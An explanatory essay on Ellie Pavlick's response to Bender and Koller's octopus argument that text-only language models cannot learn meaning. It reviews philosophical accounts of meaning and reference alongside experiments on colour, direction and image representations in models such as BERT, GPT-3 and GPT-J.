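# Ellie Pavlick's reply to Bender and Koller's octopus argument about meaning in language models

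## What do Bender and Koller argue, and how did Pavlick come into the dispute?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. In 2020 two linguists, Emily M. Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University, argued that a program which learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University who also works at Google DeepMind, agrees that such a program lacks access to the world in which people learn to speak, but argues that their conclusion does not follow without further argument and evidence. She gave her reply at length in a 2023 paper.

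In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that researchers and journalists were overclaiming when they wrote that language models "understand" or "comprehend" language, and blamed a confusion between form and meaning. Such statements had begun to appear after two prominent models of the day, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, did well on tests that seemed to require a grasp of meaning. The paper won an award at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's top conference. Most readers focused on its story about an octopus, but the argument depends more on the definitions that come before it.

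### Form, intent and standing meaning

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and communicative intent, which lies outside language. Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, such as passing on a fact, getting somebody to open a window, or being sociable.

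Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of intents. The relation contains the pairs (e, i) in which speakers can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression e means recovering i from it.

People get from an expression e to an intent i by way of the expression's standing meaning s (also called conventional meaning), which is whatever it means across all its contexts of use. A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its standing meanings, and every language has its own C. A speaker with an intent i picks an expression whose standing meaning suits the occasion. The listener reconstructs s from the words, then works out i from knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark,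 in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". Even a listener who knows whom the name stands for has to infer that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

Intents are about things outside language, such as a window, a bank account or an imaginary world. Bender and Koller take no side on what standing meanings are, but they assume that each must have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. M and C therefore both relate text to something outside it. A model trained only to predict strings receives only samples of E. Bender and Koller conclude that this is too little signal to learn M, or even C, and that more text would not help because it would only add more samples of E.

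Bender and Koller's conclusion resembles those of two older arguments. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more Chinese. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows rules to answer Chinese questions so well that nobody outside can tell. Unlike Searle, who lets the man pass, Bender and Koller predict that a system that learned only from form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Their claim about meaning is nearly true by definition for anyone who accepts their definitions, but their prediction about behaviour could turn out false. Much of the dispute that followed comes from treating these two claims as one.

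Bender and Koller also respond to a common defense of language models, that children learn a language just by hearing it. They cite research suggesting that children need more than that. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning infants picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learned a new label from a person who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. These findings are good evidence about how human children learn, but weaker evidence about whether a very different learner, with vastly more text, must learn the same way.

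### The octopus test

In the story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and very good at finding statistical patterns, but he knows no English and cannot see either island. In time he learns to predict how B will answer A. Then, feeling lonely, he cuts the cable and answers A himself, posing as B. Bender and Koller ask how long he can keep up the pretence.

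The octopus may be able to keep up small talk indefinitely. Messages about the day's events serve mainly to keep A and B company, so a reply only has to fit the earlier messages.

Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to and cannot build the catapult. But he may have noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "nails" and "mangos", and that B used to answer messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied. The episode is meant to show that A supplies the meaning. She assumes that whoever writes English sentences intends something by them, and she finds an intent that fits the reply.

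Finally, a bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O can't rely on old replies, because a good answer has to connect the words to the actual sticks and bear, and also requires some invention. Bender and Koller say O would fail here, provided A survived long enough to notice.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2 as a stand-in for O. One completion advised A to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also tried "Three plus five equals" five times without getting eight, and wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". That prediction was wrong, since later language models learned to add integers, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*. Guerzhoy suggests that Bender and Koller underestimated how much a learner's built-in biases can help it learn from data.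 The failed prediction doesn't refute their argument from definitions, but arithmetic was one of the few cases where that argument could be checked against a result.

Two weeks after the conference, Julian Michael, a doctoral student at Bender's university, published a paper-length response that addressed, among other questions, how much the argument depends on the bear scene. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael (2020) argues that the scenes are illustrations and were never meant as a diagnostic test. He quotes Bender's comment in the conference chat that the point was less whether O could fool A than what O's input lacks. On that reading, the fact that GPT-3, released the same summer, could give passable bear advice after some coaxing settles little. But Koller wrote in the same chat that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose the learner, so he still made a behavioural prediction.

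Michael also thinks the GPT-2 trials were poor evidence. GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, and a page that opens with a bear and some sticks may well continue as a joke. A bad answer could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the prompt failed to draw it out. Good answers should be interpreted with the same caution.

### Two tests that are unfair on purpose

The octopus has to learn M and C, reason, and be helpful all at once. To isolate the learning of meaning, Bender and Koller add two narrower cases.

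The first uses the programming language Java. Programs have little of the ambiguity of ordinary speech, and a program's meaning can be the function from its inputs to its outputs. A hypothetical model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run a program and give the result. In the second, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two. It is then given a photograph and asked, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?"

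Bender and Koller themselves call these tests ridiculous and say it seems patently unfair to set them, but the unfairness is deliberate. Someone who knows what Java means can run Java, and someone who knows English can answer a simple question about a picture. If it is absurd to expect either from the model, the reason must be that its training data left out the link from form to anything else.

Before publication, colleagues pointed out a flaw in the Java example. Real code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks in which a programmer states what a function should return for a given input, so the text already contains samples of input and output. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding (a connection between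 words and something other than words). Michael thinks they dismiss the objection too quickly. Suppose the text so far reads "assertEquals(f(x),". To predict what comes next, a model must in most cases work out the value of f at x, and it can do this without being told that unit tests are special. He seems right, which makes the Java example weaker than it looks, since the training text already contains some of the information it is supposed to lack.

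Michael extends the point to ordinary words. Suppose O has learned from the cable where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what the terms mean. O then surfaces and meets A, who shows him an example of each extreme. He can now pick out lavender, though nobody has ever shown it to him. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land." Bender allowed in the chat that a learner with a toehold somewhere could in principle combine it with the structure of language and get a long way. The question then becomes how big the toehold must be, and Bender and Koller give no figure in the 2020 paper.

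### What the claim covers

Bender and Koller's thesis applies only to systems trained purely on string prediction, a narrower claim than its reputation suggests. It covers any number of strings, whether they are characters, words or sentences. It does not cover a model that also learns from captioned photographs, or from dialogues with a record of whether the listener understood. Such data can conceivably teach meaning, to the extent that they represent what speakers intended. In their view, even sentence pairs labeled to show which sentence follows from which go beyond pure form, because the labels mark a relation of meaning.

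Bender and Koller write that BERT, a text-only model, has "probably learned something about meaning", in the way that grammar captures a useful but incomplete reflection of it. They also name one result that would seem to contradict them. Some translation systems learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. If these ever matched systems that do learn from translations, it would mean either that form can teach meaning after all or, as they would apparently prefer to say, that accurate translation does not require understanding.

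### Pavlick and the HANS study

Bender and Koller's paper grew out of a long Twitter thread in 2018. A week after the thread, Sebastian Ruder's newsletter *Learning Meaning in NLP* (2018) described the question as whether a model trained only on raw text can learn the meaning of a sentence. Ruder agreed with the researcher Matt Gardner that predicting text gives some signal about meaning, but that a fuller grasp needs more built-in structure. Thomas Wolf of the company Hugging Face wrote a summary, which Bender and Koller credit. Similar arguments continued after BERT appeared that autumn. In Quanta Magazine's 2025 oral history of the field, Bender recalled that Koller proposed a peer-reviewed version to end the arguments, but said that it did not end them. In the same article, Michael called his essay a "takedown", although Bender had read a draft and corrected some of his misunderstandings,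 and the essay's closing pages defend her argument as a guide to what models lack.

Neither Ruder's newsletter nor the 2020 paper mentions Pavlick as a participant in the thread. In the paper's acknowledgements, Bender and Koller thank sixteen people, including her, for discussions "without implying any agreement". She also appears in the bibliography as a co-author of one of the studies they rely on.

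That study concerns inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI, a standard collection of such problems, has about 393,000 training examples, and BERT, after further training on them, got 84% right on MNLI's own test. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models reached such scores by using shortcuts. They picked three shortcuts and built a new test, HANS, on which a model that relies on them gets half the answers wrong. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all.

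| Shortcut: assume the second sentence follows if... | Example where this fails | BERT, shortcut right | BERT, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its words occur in the first | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

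Guessing would score 50%. When the researchers swapped subject and object, pairing "The senators mentioned the artist" with "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT got none right. Three older kinds of model did about as badly or worse. People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Online workers scored 76% and three linguists scored 97%, but the workers' errors were spread evenly across both kinds of example, which suggests that they were not using the shortcuts.

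Bender and Koller treat this result as a warning that a high score on a test of meaning may reflect only patterns in the form. The study supports that warning, but it gives much less support to the claim that text-only training cannot teach meaning, because McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the MNLI examples. In MNLI, 2,158 examples fit the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 go against it, so training did little to push a model beyond the shortcut. Other work had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which suggests that it could tell subjects from objects but had not learned to use the difference in this task.

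When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT's score rose to nearly 100% on every part of HANS. Some of that gain probably came from learning the templates. On a word-order test made by other researchers, the same extra training raised BERT's score from 28% to 73% on short sentences where the shortcut fails, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Bender and Koller's thesis also excludes labeled data like MNLI, so Pavlick could stand by the study's results and still reject Bender and Koller's conclusion about text-only models.

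## Does meaning require intentions or contact with the world?

Little in Pavlick's earlier writing suggested how she would reply to Bender and Koller. In *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, Pavlick (2022) surveyed what neural networks learn about word meaning, world knowledge and how words combine. She left out grounding because researchers had not yet analysed models trained on images as closely as text-only ones. She mentioned Bender and Koller once, as vocal critics of this neglect, and agreed that grounding should be a priority.

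The survey did distinguish competence from performance, a distinction that became central to her later argument. A system's competence is the set of representations and processes it has, while its performance is how well it does on a given task. A model might encode the right relations between concepts and still write nonsense if the nonsense resembled its training text more closely than the truth did, so bad answers alone are weak evidence about what a model has learned.

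### What Pavlick grants

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, asks whether language models could serve as models of how people understand language. One common objection is that they lack grounding, and she quotes Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as an example. She calls the premise behind such arguments "impossible to disagree with": people learn and use language while perceiving things, making plans and dealing with one another, and text-only models do not.

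She also grants that "children do not learn this way", by reading the internet repeatedly and predicting each word. Her claim is about adult understanding, not how people acquire it, so she can accept everything Bender and Koller say about infants and television. But she still has to address learning, because if a text-only model ends up with meaning, it must have got it from text, which Bender and Koller say cannot happen.

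Pavlick allows that intelligence may require more than meaning does, and that communicative intent may turn out to be crucial for intelligence. She writes that she is defending what is, in her experience, the minority opinion among researchers closest to the question, and she concludes only that the debate is still "anybody's game". This is much easier to defend than the claim that language models understand, because she needs only one credible theory of meaning on which a text-only model might qualify.

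### Meaning without communication

Bender and Koller's definition of meaning requires that someone intend to communicate something and that there be a world for it to be about. Pavlick argues that critics of language models often combine these requirements into a single notion of grounding, although the two come from different philosophical traditions and face different objections. An agent could have perceptions and goals without ever communicating.

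The demand for communicative intent goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people mean things by their words because they use them to influence what others think and do. Pavlick cites a 1982 paper against this view by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who distinguished using symbols to communicate from using them to calculate. Someone adding a column of numbers is calculating, and communicates only when they tell somebody the result. A person might even invent a special notation for working out one kind of problem and never show it to anyone. Harman wrote that it would still be quite proper to say that the inventor means a particular thing by a given symbol.

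Harman's theory, conceptual role semantics, holds that a symbol's meaning comes from its role in thought and inference. Communication is one part of that role, and possibly a small one. The theory is a version of the slogan "meaning is use". Bender and Koller also discuss the slogan, but they argue that "use" refers to conveying intents to real people, not to how words are distributed in a collection of texts. They do not consider a third reading, Harman's, in which the basic use of symbols is in thinking.

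If Harman is right, a model could encode meaning without intending to communicate anything. Whether it does would depend on the computation that connects its inputs to its outputs, which researchers can examine. Pavlick says the dominant view among linguists and cognitive scientists is arguably that meaning is largely a product of computation inside the mind.

The private notation is a good counterexample to the claim that meaning requires communication, but a much weaker one to the claim that meaning requires contact with the world. Its inventor might decide, for example, that one mark stands for a weight and another for a price, and knows what weights and prices are. Many linguists who study meaning apart from communication also define a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it is true, which is the kind of interpretation Bender and Koller require of standing meanings.

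### Can relations between words be enough?

Pavlick accepts that even if meaning doesn't require communicative intent, it may still require contact with the world. "Red" might need a link to perception, and "hungry" a link to the body. She offers two ways to resist this requirement. The first extends conceptual role semantics to every word. On this internalist account, meaning depends only on how a system's internal representations relate to one another. A word's ability to refer may be part of its role, but need not be the main part.

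One of her examples is the phrase "the first baby born on 1st July 2037". People understood it in 2023 although no such baby existed, because the phrase gets its meaning by definition. Another comes from the psychologist Frank Keil's studies of what children think makes a raccoon a raccoon. No observable property of appearance or function seemed to change the children's beliefs about this. Keil concluded that the word's meaning is some unobservable "essence", and other psychologists have argued that many common concepts get their meaning from the theories people embed them in.

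Neither example establishes the general claim. A reader can work out the phrase about the baby only by already understanding "baby" and "born", and the dispute is about how anyone comes to understand such words. Bender and Koller also allow intents to concern a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind, so their definition doesn't require a real referent. The raccoon result counts against the idea that appearance fixes the meaning of "raccoon", but someone who thinks meaning depends on the outside world could welcome it, because a hidden essence is still something in the animal.

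Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, had used conceptual role directly against the octopus argument. They argue that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. Their best example is the postage stamp, which could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. People would still recognise it as a stamp because somebody pays for it and uses it to get a letter delivered. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps in advance, so learning the word cannot mean learning that set. The criticism only partly applies to Bender and Koller, because they define meaning by intents, which cover more than reference. But it does make it plausible that much of what people know about a word consists of its links to other concepts.

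Piantadosi and Hill also explain how a model might recover those links from text. People's concepts produced the text, much as gravity produces the moon's movements, and observers can infer a theory of gravity from those movements. They cite a result from physics that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a record of just one dimension. Text, they suggest, is a low-dimensional projection of how people use concepts. In the octopus argument, Bender and Koller also describe the messages on the cable as a projection of A's and B's intents into form, but they call it hopeless to reconstruct those intents without some means of hypothesising and testing them.

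The comparison with physics suggests that "hopeless" is too strong as a general rule about projections. But a reconstructed geometry gives the pattern of a system's behaviour without identifying the system as, say, a dripping tap. Similarly, the octopus may know how "coconut" relates to other words but not which thing on the beach it names. Piantadosi and Hill concede part of this, saying that the octopus lacks some aspects of conceptual role, such as physical appearance, though it has others that are sophisticated in their own right.

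Bender and Koller had already argued against theories of this kind. They wrote that meaning cannot simply be a relation between form and some kind of "deep syntax", such as a graph of the semantic relations between the parts of a sentence. A model could perhaps learn such graphs from form alone, but calling them meaning would ignore that people use language to convey intents. They make a similar argument about the internal representations of neural networks, which they say lack the interpretations that standing meanings must have and don't enable anyone to build a coconut catapult.

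Conceptual role semantics does not refute this. Someone who defines meaning as a link to something outside language can grant that a model has learned every inferential relation between English words and still deny that it has learned any meaning. To that extent, the two sides are using the word "meaning" for different things. But Bender and Koller presented their definition as the most general they could find, and said they did not need to choose among theories of standing meaning. If meaning can consist in conceptual role, they did choose, because their definition excludes a theory that philosophers and cognitive scientists take seriously. Their conclusion then holds for meaning as they define it, and Pavlick is right that extending it to meaning in general requires a further argument.

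In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) doubts that syntax can be clearly separated from inferential meaning. The ability to tell verbs from nouns may closely resemble the ability to tell processes from things. Søgaard suspects that people who call language models pure syntax would, if pressed, accept that the models grasp inferential relations and deny only that they grasp reference. Bender and Koller's concession that BERT had learned an incomplete reflection of meaning fits that suspicion.

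### Inheriting a word from other speakers

Pavlick's other reply appeals to externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on facts outside the head. Her example is her paternal grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Almost no reader has met Jean or seen a picture of her, but the name still refers to her because readers got it from someone who knows her. The philosopher Saul Kripke described how such a causal chain of speakers can connect a name to its bearer long after everyone who met the bearer has died.

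Most of what people know reaches them through a chain of other people. Pavlick borrows the cognitive scientist Nick Chater's comparison of people to termites, each adding a little to a structure that none of them understands. She notes the irony that Chater was arguing for the importance of communicative intent. She says a language model that reads what people wrote is as good a member of the chain as anyone, even for words like "red" or "soft". To support this, she cites research by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, who found that children blind from birth develop language largely as sighted children do.

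The blind children are good evidence that a learner can do without one sense, but weak evidence that a learner can do without all of them, since these children can touch and hear, and grow up with adults who talk to them about what they are doing. The example of Jean is limited in a similar way. A reader who meets her name already knows what people and grandmothers are and only has to add one more person, whereas the octopus learned all his words from intercepted messages.

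Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) appeared a month after Pavlick's paper and gave a fuller version of the externalist argument. They named her account as one of the two closest to their own. They ask the reader to imagine ants whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a text message with the same words from Luke, a student who has just read this sentence and knows nothing else about Peano. Luke's message is a false claim about Peano, while the ants' tracks aren't about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the message is about Peano because Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Luke's knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, since his one substantial belief about him better fits Kurt Gödel, who proved the result.

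They take a second case from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On Twin Earth, the stuff in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences with the word "water", yet on Earth it referred to H₂O and on Twin Earth to XYZ. If that is right, conceptual role alone does not fix reference, which counts against the internalist account that Pavlick offers alongside the causal chain. Her argument still holds, because she needs only one of the two accounts to work, but they cannot both be complete theories of meaning.

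The octopus already seems to be part of a causal chain. A and B have handled coconuts, their word "coconut" reached O through the cable, and he sends it back to A. His word can still refer to coconuts even though he couldn't recognize one. Putnam pointed out that many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because others in their community, especially experts, can tell the difference. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, O's message might well be about coconuts if he counts as a member of A and B's speech community.

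Showing that a model's words refer would not directly answer Bender and Koller, as Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge in a footnote. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on form cannot *learn* the relation between words and what they mean, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words refer. O could write a true sentence about coconuts and still be unable to work out what A wants from him. Pavlick blurs this distinction when she writes that readers of her paper are "learning the meaning" of her grandmother's name. They do learn something, but the causal chain alone guarantees only that the name refers to Jean.

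Mandelkern and Linzen end with a human counterpart to the octopus. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages like "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to accept that his words refer to things outside. They are probably right, but Izzy wants something and exchanges messages with people who respond to him. Bender and Koller exclude learning through that kind of interaction from their thesis, and the octopus has no such interaction until he cuts the cable.

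### The return of intention

Copying a word may not be enough to inherit its reference. On one common view, a speaker must also intend to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reject demanding versions of this requirement, because Luke can refer to Peano without an accurate idea of him, and small children refer to things without thinking about reference. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs some implicit intention to go along with the community's use. Luke has this intention and ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do.

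This complicates Pavlick's separation of intent from the rest of grounding. Her causal chain was supposed to link a system without communicative intent to the world, but the chain may itself depend on an intention, though a more modest one than wanting to tell somebody something. The octopus is clever and lonely and wants to pass for B, so he probably intends to use words as B does. Bender and Koller gave him a mind in their story, but it is much less clear that a text-prediction program has anything similar.

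Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a model's words could refer to things without the model intending anything. They consider n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word based on which words followed the previous few in some collection of text. If such a program prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to Shakespeare derivatively, because a causal chain connects it to a word that a person wrote. But hardly anybody thinks that an n-gram model understands English, so showing that a model's words refer in this way doesn't show that the model understands them.

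Several critics reject the causal argument. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not generally ground its reference, drawing on philosophical work about explaining why one thing happened rather than another. A difference in history might explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ without explaining why the word refers to anything at all. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position. According to Søgaard, they accept the causal account for some kinds of word but not as a general theory. That limit seems sensible, since the causal account is most convincing for proper names such as "Jean" and "Peano", and "soft" is not a proper name.

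Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, oppose both of Pavlick's replies. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. They deny that deferring to other speakers can replace the intentions, or that conceptual roles alone could define meaning. By contrast, Piantadosi and Hill had thought it probable that large models plan implicitly as they write, and that a sentence produced from an internal state with the right conceptual role is to that extent intended. Whether this counts as intending depends on how much an intention requires. Mandelkern and Linzen list consciousness, a grasp of other minds and goals of one's own as possible requirements, and warn against asking more of models than of children.

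### Training history, and where Pavlick stands

Other philosophers look to a model's training for the source of meaning. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that the basic one is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents. On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of human writers, and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state because that information was useful. They do not claim that language models understand anything.

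After the paper's final publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière call fine-tuning their most straightforward case. Developers use this further training to make a chatbot's answers more helpful, harmless and accurate. If training preserves an internal state because it helps to produce true answers, the state's success depends on how the world is. But Bender and Koller's thesis does not cover this kind of feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models trained only to predict text. Their example is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game and comes to track the board because this helps it predict. However, a list of moves determines the position of every piece, while ordinary conversation leaves far more of the world unstated.

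Søgaard objects that tying reference to feedback has absurd results. Suppose a model is already so good that fine-tuning changes none of its parameters. The model would be identical before and after fine-tuning, yet its words would refer only afterwards. This may not trouble anyone persuaded by Twin Earth, who already accepts that speakers who are alike on the inside can refer to different things. Søgaard also objects to causal chains in general, because a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would be connected to just as many human writers as a good model. This objection is harder to dismiss, at least for anyone who wants causal chains to explain understanding.

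Søgaard, who had worked with Pavlick on an experiment about colour words, sorts the published views into five positions:

| What a language model has | Who holds this, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|
| Syntax only | Bender and Koller |
| Inferential meaning but no reference | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| Inferential meaning, and reference because its internal structure matches that of the world | Pavlick |
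| Inferential meaning, and reference through chains of speakers | Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald |
| Inferential meaning, and reference only after training on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

Søgaard defends a combination of the third and fourth, in which colour words get their reference mainly from matching structure and proper names mainly from chains of speakers. His placement of Pavlick fits her paper's experiments better than its philosophy. Her defence of conceptual role belongs in the second row and her grandmother example in the fourth, and she says it doesn't matter for her purposes which theory is correct. She argues that if a lack of grounding does not rule language models out from the start, researchers have to find out whether the models represent things like colours and directions differently from a system that has access to them.

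## What do experiments on text-only models show?

If philosophy leaves open whether text-only models have meaning, experiments might help. Pavlick counts only those that reveal a model's competence, not just its performance. She admits that this standard is stricter than any that people apply to each other, since researchers cannot inspect human brains as closely. But a black box that predicts well does little to explain understanding. The standard applies to both critics and defenders of language models.

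This excludes much of the evidence critics used. In one test, people and language models from 2022 had to suggest ways to get a sofa onto a roof without a pulley, a ladder or a crane, and the models did far worse. But people differ from those models in many ways, and the researchers had no grounded model for comparison, so the gap may have had nothing to do with grounding.

### The isomorphism test

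Pavlick prefers to compare the concepts themselves. Two sets of representations are isomorphic if a one-to-one matching between them preserves every relation. If the relation is distance, for example, the matching f must satisfy d(a, b) = d′(f(a), f(b)) for every pair of concepts a and b. If a text-only model's concepts were isomorphic to those of a system that can see and act, any computation on the grounded concepts could in principle run on the ungrounded ones with the same result. The lack of grounding would then matter much less. Pavlick calls this comparison only a first step, since two systems could share representations and still compute different things with them.

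Colour suits the test because psychologists have measured the differences people see between colours. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev, Pavlick and colleagues used CIELAB, a colour space in which distance tracks perceived difference. They took 18 common colour words from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour chips. For every pair of words, they compared the similarity of the colours with the similarity of the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the words in BERT and two related models.

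When the researchers placed the colour words in simple sentences, the best layer of BERT gave a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was no longer significant when they shuffled the colours, so the resemblance is real, but it is far from isomorphism. It also doesn't require a large language model, since FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23.

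In a second test, Abdou and colleagues looked for a linear map (one that can only recombine coordinates by fixed weights) from the word vectors to the colours of the chips. They scored each map by the share of variation it explained, minus the share it explained after they shuffled the chips' colours. BERT scored 0.76, and simple counts of neighbouring words scored 0.70 to 0.72. The test is easier than these better-looking scores suggest, because each chip's vector was an average of the vectors for the names people gave it. A chip that half of them called blue and half called green therefore landed midway between the two words. That information came from people looking at the chips. A linear map could probably use it even if the vectors for "blue" and "green" were arbitrary, and shuffling the colours would not reveal this.

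Pavlick says that colour words with more than one sense complicated the match. She gives "orange" and "violet" as examples, though both were among the better-matched words in the first test. She calls the mixed results "a feature rather than a bug", since conceptual role semantics implies that a colour word's meaning should include more than how the colour looks. That is reasonable, but it makes the test hard to fail, because a mismatch is taken as evidence of something richer while a match is still taken as evidence of perceptual structure.

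### Naming colours in a rotated world

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model could work out a whole set of concepts from examples of a few. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3. The examples went into the prompt, so the model's parameters never changed. For colours, each example paired a name with an RGB code, three numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue. For directions, each example paired a word such as "northeast" with a grid of 0s containing a single 1, whose position showed the direction.

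The prompt covered only part of each domain. For directions, it might include examples of north and east, and the model then had to name south and west. For colours, it included the six primary and secondary colours and 57 shades close to one of them, and the model had to name colours from elsewhere in the space.

Web pages are full of tables of colour codes, so GPT-3 could have memorised the answers. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour space, which changes every code but keeps the distances between colours. A simpler rotation than theirs illustrates the idea. Move each code (r, g, b) to (b, r, g):

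| Colour | Usual code | Code after this rotation |
|---|---|---|
| red | (255, 0, 0) | (0, 255, 0) |
| blue | (0, 0, 255) | (255, 0, 0) |
| purple | (128, 0, 128) | (128, 128, 0) |

Purple still lies midway between red and blue. A model that relies on a memorised table will call (0, 255, 0) green and get it wrong, while a model that uses the relations between colours can adapt. In a third condition the researchers assigned names to codes at random, which destroyed the relations as well. GPT-3's first answers were right this often:

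| Concepts missing from the prompt | Usual world | Rotated | Random | Guessing a word of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | 0% |

The paper's text gives over 40% for colours, but its results table gives 23%. The largest GPT-2 scored between 10% and 14% in the usual world. GPT-3's errors were often sensible, such as "wine" for dark red. Its answers averaged 96 units from the right colour, compared with 175 for a random colour.

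*Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the rotated result as evidence that GPT-3 had learned the structure of colour space and was not reciting codes. The result does count against recitation, but GPT-3 could also have copied names from the prompt. Patel and Pavlick accepted any part of the correct name, so "blue" was a correct answer for navy blue. The prompt always included blue, so a model could give that answer by finding the nearest code in the prompt and copying its name. Copying would work equally well in the rotated world and fail in the random one. Patel and Pavlick report that requiring the exact name lowered the scores but left the trends unchanged, so copying is probably not the whole explanation.

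### Pictures in a frozen language model

Colour codes capture little of what people see. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022), a study from Pavlick's group, used real pictures. The researchers took GPT-J, a text-only model with six billion parameters, and an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors. They froze both, meaning that training could not alter them, and trained a single linear map between them. This map fed the picture's vectors into GPT-J where word vectors normally go, and GPT-J then had to write a caption.

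The encoders differed in how much language their training included. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, and NFRN50 from pictures with category labels. BEIT learned only by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which makes it the most important case for Pavlick.

| Image encoder | Caption score | Named the right animal | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (captions) | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
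| NFRN50 (category labels) | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT (pictures only) | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NFRN50 with random weights | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No picture | – | – | 37.0% |

The caption score measures overlap with captions that people wrote. With CLIP, the frozen system did about as well as one in which the researchers had also trained the image encoder and added trainable parts to the language model. With BEIT, the captions were far better than with a random encoder, but vague. GPT-J might mistake a tennis racket for a baseball bat, or name a wrong animal with a similar habitat or body. On questions about pictures, after four worked examples, GPT-J did worse with BEIT's input than with no picture.

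Merullo and colleagues conclude that text-only and picture-only models share coarse perceptual concepts but not the finer categories that words mark. The caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0 when they used a version of the image encoder BEIT that had been further trained on category labels. Much of the close match between pictures and words therefore appears only after the image encoder has been trained with words.

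GPT-3 and GPT-J are now several generations old, and their scores are not an upper limit on what later text-only models could do. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that language models and vision models become more alike in structure as they get larger.

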